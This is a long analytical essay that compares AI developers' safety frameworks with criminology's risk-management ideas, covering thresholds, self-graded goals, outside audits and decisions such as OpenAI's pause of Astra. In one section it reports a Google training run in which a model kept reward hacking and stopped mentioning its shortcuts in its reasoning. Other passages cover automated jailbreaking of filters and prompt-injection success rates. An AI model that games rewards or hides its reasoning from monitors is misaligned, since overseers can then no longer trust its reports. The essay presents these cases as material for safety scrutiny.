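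The last criterion excludes most harms that build up slowly. If AI cost a million workers $200,000 each over their careers, the total loss would be $200 billion, enough to count as severe. The loss would still fail this criterion, because the workers would not lose the money all at once and a government could feasibly compensate them. OpenAI asks whether a remedy is feasible, not whether anyone will provide it. Parole agencies, for example, could feasibly have offered services to former prisoners, but many offered surveillance instead.

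### How persuasion left and came back

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the company would instead deal with it through the Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

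OpenAI explained in the framework that it excluded persuasion risks because they did not fit the criteria and because many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as state laws on labelling the source of AI-generated content.

The second reason resembles the criminologists' argument because it traces a harm to conditions in society, but OpenAI used it to take persuasion off the list. For biological weapons, it combines a capability threshold with societal solutions. Its response to the highest level of biological capability includes contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI could likewise have kept a threshold for persuasion while supporting labelling laws.

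The first reason is harder to assess because OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion failed, though it referred to its definition of severe harm. Propaganda can contribute to wars and massacres, so persuasion could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths, but it would be very difficult to show that a particular model had made such an outcome more likely. Election manipulation fits the last criterion better than the severity test, because a manipulated result may be practically impossible to reverse even if nobody has died and the economic damage is uncertain.

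Fortune (2025) reported that some specialists praised the revision for its clearer categories and its greater attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others objected. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz listed the removal of persuasion first among the complaints, as a sign that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding important risks. He also noted that other companies shared several of the faults he found.

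Thirteen months later, on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document brings persuasion back as "harmful manipulation", which it lists as a systemic risk beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other organised attempts to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

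OpenAI had excluded manipulation by its own criteria, but later included it in the document it wrote for regulators to satisfy both California's law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI doesn't say which of the two led it to include manipulation. The European code is the more likely reason, because California's definition depends on deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a single incident, which an influence operation would rarely cause.

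Manipulation still has a weak position in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI sets out capability tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. There is a good argument for this, since the success of an influence operation depends on fake accounts, money and a receptive audience, and testing the model alone would reveal little about any of them.

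But monitoring can't help with the decision to release a model. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but nobody can apply that rule to manipulation until the company describes an unacceptable level. The legal document brings one improvement, which is that OpenAI now says it will record why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. Since manipulation is one of those risks, the company should have to write down a reason for accepting it.

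### Capability growth as a given

In criminology the neglected causes include unemployment, poverty and racism. For AI developers the nearest equivalent is rapid growth in capability, since the dangers in their frameworks mostly begin when a model becomes able to do something new. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats this growth largely as a fact to plan around. OpenAI introduces its reasons for the revision with "Our environment is changing in four key ways". The first two are that stronger models will need more planning, and that OpenAI releases models more often than before, so its tests must keep up.

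A parole board can reasonably describe unemployment as part of its environment because it has no control over the labour market. OpenAI decides how capable its next model will be and when to release it. The charge of ignoring causes is therefore stronger against a developer than against the board, at least where the developer's own decisions are the cause.

OpenAI's answer to this charge, given in its framework, is that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". A company can filter requests, restrict access and guard a model's weights while the model keeps improving. OpenAI also expects the tracked capabilities to bring great benefits, because the skill that helps an attacker find a software flaw also helps a defender fix it. The comparison with crime is unfair to developers in this respect. Few people would regret a fall in unemployment, but slower progress in AI might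 delay a medical treatment. Developers therefore have a reason to manage the effects of growing capability instead of limiting it, while a legislature that neglects poverty has no similar reason.

Part of OpenAI's framework treats growth itself as a danger. One of its three tracked categories is AI self-improvement, in which models speed up the research that produces better models. This reaches the "Critical" level if AI can do research better than human scientists, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeps this up for several months. Tripling the pace of progress would not meet the speed test. At the lower "High" level, where a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant, the framework requires better security but doesn't require anyone to slow down.

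At the Critical level in each of the three categories, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, so it doesn't take growth entirely as given. But the halt ends once the company has specified what protection would be good enough, and nobody has to ask then whether the next increase in capability is worth having.

OpenAI came close to this clause in August 2026 with a model called Astra. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, after concluding that Astra might already be at that level in cybersecurity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused "some" internal work on the model. According to Constantin, OpenAI also paused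 about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest training run on hold, and required monitoring that adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power its most capable training runs need.

These costs were real and count against the claim that developers never interfere with growth, but they did not amount to a general halt. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and explained what stronger safeguards its release would require.

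Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The developer would have to justify continuing, whereas under a capability threshold training continues unless a test raises an alarm. OpenAI was still writing the framework for applying the rule, and admitted that such documents were not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

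Anthropic has also slowed down, although in February it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei mainly wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that he presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to a specific incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

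The announcement came in an essay that followed one from September calling for slower development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new essay's proposed principles for legislation include a speed limit on self-improvement. Such a law would act on a cause of the danger and would bind companies that did not want to slow down.

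Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the danger as a natural hazard. But Amodei argues for "how" in a world where many organisations can already build powerful AI, and so he takes the race itself as given. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

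In their statement of the same day, Altman and Brockman do name competition as one cause of rapid growth. They favour it because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Alongside the limits they propose, OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

By late 2026, the leaders of both companies were openly discussing the pace of development, so critics could no longer simply say that they ignore it. The criticism applies better to the purpose of their pauses, which is to let safeguards catch up. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to filling this gap, because they explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. A company would address the cause more directly if it made that judgment before training began and said what would lead it not to build the model at all.

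### Present harms and the other policies

Other critics accept that catastrophes matter but object to what the emphasis on them leaves out. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that use the word "safe" differently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination among the harms, which people can suffer when a system is working normally. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, concentrated on mass casualties and enormous financial damage, so a model could be safe by either document's standard and unsafe by the other's.

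Wang recalls a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave around the time of the 2023 British AI safety summit. Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang uses the remark to ask whose safety is at stake. A warning about all of humanity doesn't identify anyone in particular, so it can draw attention away from people whom automated hiring or welfare systems already treat badly. Wang also argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" can serve commercial and political interests and close off debate.

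This is close to Eaglin's worry that a technical vocabulary takes away the words people need to object. If "safe" comes to mean "below the thresholds", a company can truthfully call a model safe even if the model helps an abuser. In 2025, OpenAI was careful to write that its earlier models had been safe to deploy "in the areas tracked" by the framework, but that qualification is easily lost in a headline.

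OpenAI says its framework is narrow on purpose. In a footnote, it explains that its other safety measures deal with many less severe harms, and that the high bar is meant to give the worst risks the attention they deserve. Its public policy agenda partly supports this, since it lists youth safety, help for workers through economic change, and deepfakes under separate headings from frontier model safety (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise leaves lesser harms to its other policies.

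The reply succeeds as a defence of specialisation. A hospital's emergency department isn't expected to treat every illness, and a committee that had to consider every complaint about a chatbot might overlook the one warning about a pathogen. Severe harms also need more work in advance, because courts and legislatures can correct many smaller harms afterwards but cannot undo a pandemic. The claim that work on catastrophes crowds out work on discrimination may be true, but it needs evidence that Wang's article, an argument about language and priorities, doesn't provide.

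The reply is much weaker on whether the other policies are equivalent. Tracking a capability brings tests before release, written reports, review by senior staff, oversight by a board committee, and a promise to withhold the model if the safeguards are inadequate. Removing a harm from the framework removes these protections, even when another policy mentions the harm. OpenAI's referral criteria in the Tumbler Ridge case were one such policy. They covered violence by users, and employees applied them, but the Preparedness Framework did not require the company to report how many dangerous users it expected to miss.

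Public policy proposals are an even weaker substitute, since they mostly concern what governments and schools should do. A company can publish a sensible proposal to help displaced workers without saying whether any level of job loss would change its own plans.

OpenAI publishes the point at which it would withhold a model over biological weapons risk, though the wording is vague. Neither of its frameworks gives such a point for persuasion, deepfakes or lost jobs. For some of these harms, restricting one feature would do more good than withholding the model, with fewer drawbacks. OpenAI could keep its framework narrow and still publish, for each harm it leaves out, who is responsible for addressing it and what evidence would make the company restrict a product.

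## Measuring the institution's own work instead of its results

A company that puts someone in charge of preventing a harm still needs to know whether that person is succeeding, and the obvious test is whether the harm has become rarer. Feeley and Simon noticed that penal agencies had moved away from such tests and begun to judge themselves by indicators they could control.

### Hearings and returns to prison

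A court can report the average time between an arrest and a hearing. Its managers can shorten that time by hiring clerks or changing the schedule, but the crime rate depends on jobs, drugs, the age of the population and other things no court controls. Feeley and Simon argued that managers who choose indicators like hearing delays ensure that their problems will have solutions. Choosing them can be reasonable, since a defendant who can't raise bail cares a great deal whether the wait is three days or ten. But a court could halve its delays and report progress even as its decisions got worse.

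Feeley and Simon's other example is the share of parolees who go back to prison. Each return counted as a failure when parole aimed at reform, but once parole became surveillance, officials could present it as proof that supervision worked, because an officer had caught someone dangerous.

Suppose a parole agency supervises 1,000 people and returns 300 of them to prison in a year. It then introduces weekly drug tests and returns 450 the next year. Under the older standard the extra 150 are failures, and under the newer one they are dangerous people taken off the street. The increase doesn't show whether parolees committed more crimes, because the number returned also depends on how closely officers monitored them.

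*The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, argues that organisations of many kinds, not only prisons, increasingly manage the risk to their own reputation alongside the risks they exist to deal with. A social worker, for example, has to consider both whether a child is in danger and how the file will look at an inquiry. Power feared that the second worry was displacing the first, and that professionals were hedging their opinions so heavily that nobody could use them. His earlier work described auditors who check that an organisation has a system of controls but seldom examine the work itself.

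An AI developer also faces the risk that its model will help a poisoner and the risk that the public will blame the company. Much of the same paperwork helps reduce both, so outsiders can't easily judge the company's motive.

### How Anthropic grades its own goals

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. It also archives the original wording of old goals in *Previous goals*, so readers can compare each grade with the goal as first written.

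| Goal set in February 2026 | What Anthropic had to do | Its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Moonshot" security research | Choose and begin one to three projects | Achieved in April |
| Data retention | Write an internal report | Achieved in April |
| Roadmap for policymakers | Share a set of policy proposals | Achieved by July |
| Internal red-teaming | Find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants together | Achieved in October |
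| Upholding Claude's constitution | Check training data, assess models' behaviour and thoroughly test those assessments | Retired in October |

On 2 April Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of its AI safety goals, one by starting two of the security projects and the other by finishing the report on how long to keep customers' data, which affects how well it can detect misuse. Both claims are accurate, but a company can do these things without making any model harder to steal or misuse. Anthropic presented these goals as first steps, and it replaced the goal of starting projects with more detailed ones. It set no further public goal for data retention, though it said a major project was under way.

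Those more detailed security goals show how much latitude a company has when it grades itself. One project would simulate Anthropic's work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. In May, Anthropic moved the project's first deadline from the middle of that month to the end of September so staff could work on broader security improvements. In October, it judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" but acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical controls. An outside grader might have given partial credit, but the deadline strictly covered only an inventory of components and a preliminary study of costs and timelines, and Anthropic had built working prototypes.

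The goal for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own defences to find their weaknesses, required a result that Anthropic could have failed to get. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with people who had competed for rewards by breaking its biological weapons filters. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of filter. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 contests and tied the other. It needed one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months.

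That is good evidence about the attacker, even though Anthropic ran and judged the contest, but weaker evidence about the defence. A machine that can find better jailbreaks in two days is a threat until someone fixes the weaknesses it finds, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the rate at which the filters still fail.

Anthropic retired its alignment goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date. The goal concerned Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic reported that it had done much of the work but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later rerun of the check flagged nothing.

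An empty result could mean that the data were clean or that the check was poor. The manager in Braithwaite's study could tell the difference by slipping weak drug samples in among the others. Anthropic could plant known violations in the data and count how many the check catches. It already does something close to this when it tests its assessments on deliberately misaligned models, but it mentions no such test in its account of the data check.

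The retired goal also included the closest thing on the roadmap to a measure of results. In the long term, Anthropic wanted egregious violations of the constitution to be rare in real use unless a user had jailbroken the model. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that the roadmap now has no alignment goal. Anthropic says it is still considering which goals would work best.

Anthropic's reason for publishing goals is an answer to Power. The company calls them a "forcing function", meaning that the prospect of missing a public goal pushes departments to cooperate on work that may conflict with commercial priorities. It is deliberately using the risk to its reputation to get safety work done. This works only if outsiders can tell when the company misses a goal. Under one of its new goals, due on 15 January 2027, Anthropic will publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development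 or an explanation of why it decided not to, so it can miss this goal only by publishing neither.

### Who checks the company's judgement

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time and that the right executives approved it without judging whether the report was correct. The review closely resembles the auditing that Power described. It still has some use, since Anthropic's own review in 2024 found late and incomplete tests, and an outsider may find lapses the company missed.

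The policy's provisions for external review of Risk Reports go much further. Reviewers would see almost everything, including passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. They would judge the company's reasoning, explain where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk and assess whether the redactions were reasonable. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income and reputation.

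Such a review deals with substance, but Anthropic must obtain one only if its trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified one of the tests for crossing the threshold. If AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged, Anthropic would not count that as the "dramatic acceleration" it is looking for. That is reasonable for a threshold about runaway progress, but it is less obviously a good reason to do without an outside reviewer, since the company would by then depend heavily on AI in its research.

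thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. The policy does leave the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee who oversees the policy. The objection is too strong for cases where an outside reviewer publishes a disagreement, because Anthropic would then have to defend its decision to people who had read the criticism.

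In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also disclose any roadmap goals it missed and say whether its decisions to use certain models internally between reports still seem reasonable given what it has learned since. This is the closest its policy comes to a parole board following up on the people it released.

### What a score of 18 per cent means

Outsiders have graded the frameworks too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, scores the documents of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement, so readers can dispute it.

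The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic had the highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 per cent. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied whichever developer did best on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
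| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

The low scores for analysis are partly excusable, because even the imaginary company reaches only 39 per cent and some of the methods may not exist yet. Governance covers who makes decisions, who may challenge them and who audits them. Low scores there are harder to excuse, because a company can appoint a senior risk officer without any scientific discovery. Yet the median developer scored zero for having one, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

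These scores measure what companies write in their frameworks rather than how safe the companies are. The researchers list this as a limitation, and also say that scoring is subjective and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company could quickly raise its score by adding a risk officer with no authority to its framework, while a careful company with a badly written framework would score poorly. Some of the researchers also helped write the risk management proposal that supplied the criteria. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the study appeared.

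The study is more persuasive about what outsiders can learn from a framework. Most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, so nobody can show that a company broke its promise. The researchers conclude that current frameworks may do more to help companies improve their own methods than to help others hold those companies to account.

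### The shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

An indicator can mislead even the people who collect it. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without properly doing the task. For example, it might rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well.

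The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes. During the run, words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the words connected with hacking would have thought that the cheating had fallen by more than half.

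If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. The number of silent ones would have risen from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the grading process. The model in that run kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any product, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

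Training rewarded Google's model for a cleaner record, and the record became cleaner without any manager choosing a flattering statistic. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The reasoning stays useful as an indicator because models aren't rewarded for making it look better. Companies will find it harder to remove such rewards for their staff. If a developer paid testers a bonus for every jailbreak they closed, for example, they would have a reason to look for easy ones.

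### What developers can count before a catastrophe

Developers have a strong reply to critics who demand results, which is that they cannot wait for catastrophes to happen and then count them. The SaferAI researchers point out that older industries learned gradually from accidents, while some AI harms could be irreversible. A company that has never caused a catastrophe may also have been lucky. Developers therefore have to measure their precautions. These precautions have sometimes changed their decisions, as when OpenAI paused some work on Astra.

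Other hazardous industries also measure their own work. Airlines record completed inspections, and chemical plants track overdue repairs to safety equipment. They have good reason not to rely on results alone. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge how safe its American refineries were. Injuries from falls and similar accidents are real outcomes and easy to count, but they revealed little about the danger of an explosion. An AI developer that counted only complaints about inaccurate answers would make the same mistake.

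Refineries can also count smaller events that might have led to a disaster, such as leaks of flammable liquid. These happen often enough to count and are close enough to an explosion to be informative. If plants with fewer overdue repairs also have fewer leaks, managers have some reason to trust the repair figures as a measure of safety.

AI developers have similar events to count. For incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, a company could report how many there were, how long it took to notice each one and whether the victim noticed first. It could do the same for near misses, such as the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in late May. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which, unlike the aviation regulator, cannot punish them. An equivalent body for AI might have asked OpenAI why it resumed the tests.

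Developers already publish some failure rates for safeguards. 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch of Gemini 4 Argon, gives results from a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The attacks succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time against Argon and 8.5 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

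Even the lower rate may not protect a model from a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had a 0.7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50 per cent. At 8.5 per cent, success would be almost certain. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failure and a defender may block the account. Developers should therefore also report what happens under repeated attack.

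Developers could also publish failure rates for their decisions about users. After Tumbler Ridge, the obvious rate to publish would be how often banned users return with a second account.

All these counts have the same weakness as returns to prison, because a developer that looks harder will find more. Planted cases can correct for some of this. Suppose an outside tester plants 100 attacks, and the developer's monitors catch 90 of them and 45 real ones. The true number of real attacks is probably about 45/0.9, or 50. If the monitors catch 95 of 100 planted attacks and 57 real ones the next year, the estimate rises to 57/0.95, or 60, so better detection explains only part of the increase in real attacks caught. The method depends on planted attacks being about as hard to spot as real ones, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to design them.

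## What institutions do when a threshold is reached

With better counts, a developer might learn that its model has reached a threshold, but a written policy doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the finding. Penal agencies have had risk instruments for much longer than AI developers have had safety frameworks, and several researchers have studied what officials do with the scores.

### Parole agents and judges

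The criminologist Mona Lynch observed a parole office in central California to find out whether the new penology had reached parole agents. In *Waste Managers?* (1998), she reported that senior managers had organised the work much as Feeley and Simon described, but that the agents resisted. They resented the paperwork, dealt with parolees as individuals and trusted their own judgement about who was dangerous. But they saw themselves mainly as law enforcers and did not use this freedom to bring back rehabilitation, so a parolee whose agent ignored the official classification was not necessarily better off.

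In *How Iron Is the Iron Cage of New Penology?* (2006), Leonidas Cheliotis used such resistance to make a general objection to Feeley and Simon's account. The iron cage is the sociologist Max Weber's image for a bureaucracy that traps the people inside it. Cheliotis argued that Feeley and Simon had left out the choices of the people who carry out penal policy, and that they had too little evidence to describe a whole system. On this view, the new penology is a hypothesis, or at most a warning about what punishment could become.

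Feeley had already conceded part of this in a paper for a 2003 conference in Edinburgh. Some critics had told him that only the jargon was new, and others that vengeful politics had overtaken the technocrats. A third group said that he and Simon had replaced real officials with abstract forces. He agreed that officials' judgement had not suddenly disappeared, and wrote that if he and Simon had suggested otherwise, they had put it badly. But he still thought that a new technique could trap reformers in the way of thinking that came with it. If so, an instrument can change what officials pay attention to even when they often disregard its recommendations.

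Lynch studied one office, but two larger studies of judges had similar results. In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Release without payment became the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson traced the effects in records of more than one million criminal cases. The kind of bail judges set changed quite sharply, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Some of those who no longer had to pay would probably have found the money anyway. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and offences before trial also increased.

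*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode the presumption more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

In 2002, Virginia gave its judges a risk assessment tool for sentencing non-violent offenders. Legislators hoped to keep a quarter of prison-bound offenders out of prison, using the tool to identify those with the lowest risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change. Judges responded to the scores, giving shorter sentences to low-scoring defendants and longer ones to high-scoring defendants. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

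Part of the explanation was age. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raised the score, but judges went on treating young defendants leniently because they considered them less blameworthy. This leniency is better understood as a disagreement about what a sentence is for than as a mistake, though it would be a mistake if only prediction mattered. The judges' position was respectable, and the tool could not represent it.

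In Virginia, judges' discretion restored a value that the score left out, while in Kentucky it mostly undid a reform that the legislature had passed. In both states the instrument had more influence when it was new. A company's first response to a threshold may likewise be a poor guide to its later responses.

### How a warning sign becomes normal

Officials can also follow a procedure faithfully and still miss a danger. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the cold had stiffened the rubber seals meant to close it.

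Engineers had first seen damage to such a seal in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any damage. They investigated, reasoned that the joint had enough margin and a backup seal, and formally accepted the risk. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Each successful flight seemed to confirm their reasoning, and they came to consider a wider range of damage normal.

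The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found from the records that people had mostly followed the rules, including the rules for accepting risk, although she had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (about 12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The engineers were right, but their data were incomplete and they could not prove their case in the form the procedure required. NASA managers questioned the data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

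Other accounts of the accident put more weight on commercial and political pressure to keep flying. Vaughan did not deny the pressure but thought it had shaped what engineers and managers regarded as ordinary, so nobody had to knowingly risk lives. Her explanation is more worrying for a company with a safety framework, because honest staff and complete records would not prevent the same thing there.

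Suppose a developer compares each new model with the last one and tolerates a 5 per cent rise in how often the model deceives its users. If every release rose by the full 5 per cent, the rate would be about 63 per cent higher after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no release would look much worse than the one before. A fixed limit would catch this, provided the developer did not revise the limit.

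### What OpenAI's framework requires on paper

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what the framework's April 2025 text obliges anyone to do. It uses the concept of an affordance, which is what an object lets a particular person do, given whether they know about it and have the skill to use it. The method sorts a policy's clauses by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and treats only demands and refusals as binding.

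Coggins and colleagues sorted the clauses for three decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates; the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees who recommend safeguards; and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the framework's coverage with a catalogue of AI risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain. They concluded that the framework requests tests in only three of the catalogue's 24 categories and requires them in none.

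Coggins and colleagues found that leadership appoints the advisory group, decides how much money and staff the work gets, and may reject the group's recommendations. Leadership may also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This is the only clause they classified as a refusal for the three decision-makers, so the firmest rule they found protects the chief executive's freedom to act.

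The board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Coggins and colleagues doubt the committee's independence because Sam Altman helped to lead it, but they rely on an announcement from May 2024. That September, Altman left the committee and OpenAI reorganised it under an outside chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee is therefore more independent than they suggest, though it still has to choose to use its powers.

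They also criticise OpenAI for encouraging the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, since the 2025 text dropped that label and attached no safeguards to it. This criticism is less persuasive because the 2023 version already allowed OpenAI to release models at that level, which was below the point where the company thought extra protection was necessary. Every framework has some level below which it requires no action, though a critic can object that OpenAI set that level too high.

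Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework doesn't guarantee any risk mitigation. This is correct, but it follows almost automatically from their method. They point out that the framework is physically just a PDF file. By that standard no company policy could require anything, and neither could a statute until courts and officials enforced it. They acknowledge that they left out the regulatory context, which has since changed because California now holds large developers to their published frameworks. Their analysis does establish who may decide, but only the record of actual decisions can show how leaders use that freedom.

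### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, Jared Kaplan, had authority over the final decision.

Anthropic had published its plans for the safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. Besides the filters, the plans included slower programs that would look for misuse afterwards. More than one person would have to approve access to the weights, and employees would have to justify each request. The company called these plans non-binding.

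Anthropic did not publish a total cost. Its researchers had reported in early 2025 that a prototype of the filters increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7 per cent and slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. The production version may have needed less computing power, but even a fraction of that increase is a real expense for a company that sells access to its models.

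Here the framework probably did cause the safeguards. It made them a condition of releasing a model that might have reached the threshold, and it gave staff a reason to start building them early. The case is weaker evidence on whether a threshold can stop a release, because the safeguards were ready when the model was. Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days earlier, by excluding more kinds of insider. Either the original standard would have delayed the model and the company changed it before it could, or Anthropic could have met it and the exclusion was unnecessary at that point.

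### The Astra decisions

OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level faced its first test in August 2026, with Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
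| 18 August | Said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI has explained the restraint in more than one way. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped "because everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because the company then took extra time over safety. But on 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). In its announcement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons.

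Given the dates, the break-in is the likelier cause of the two-week pause. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the break-in, which it had connected with its own models by 20 July. It reached its conclusion about Astra only on the night of 6 August, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework better explains the restrictions on Astra itself, which OpenAI announced the next morning and justified by citing the Critical threshold.

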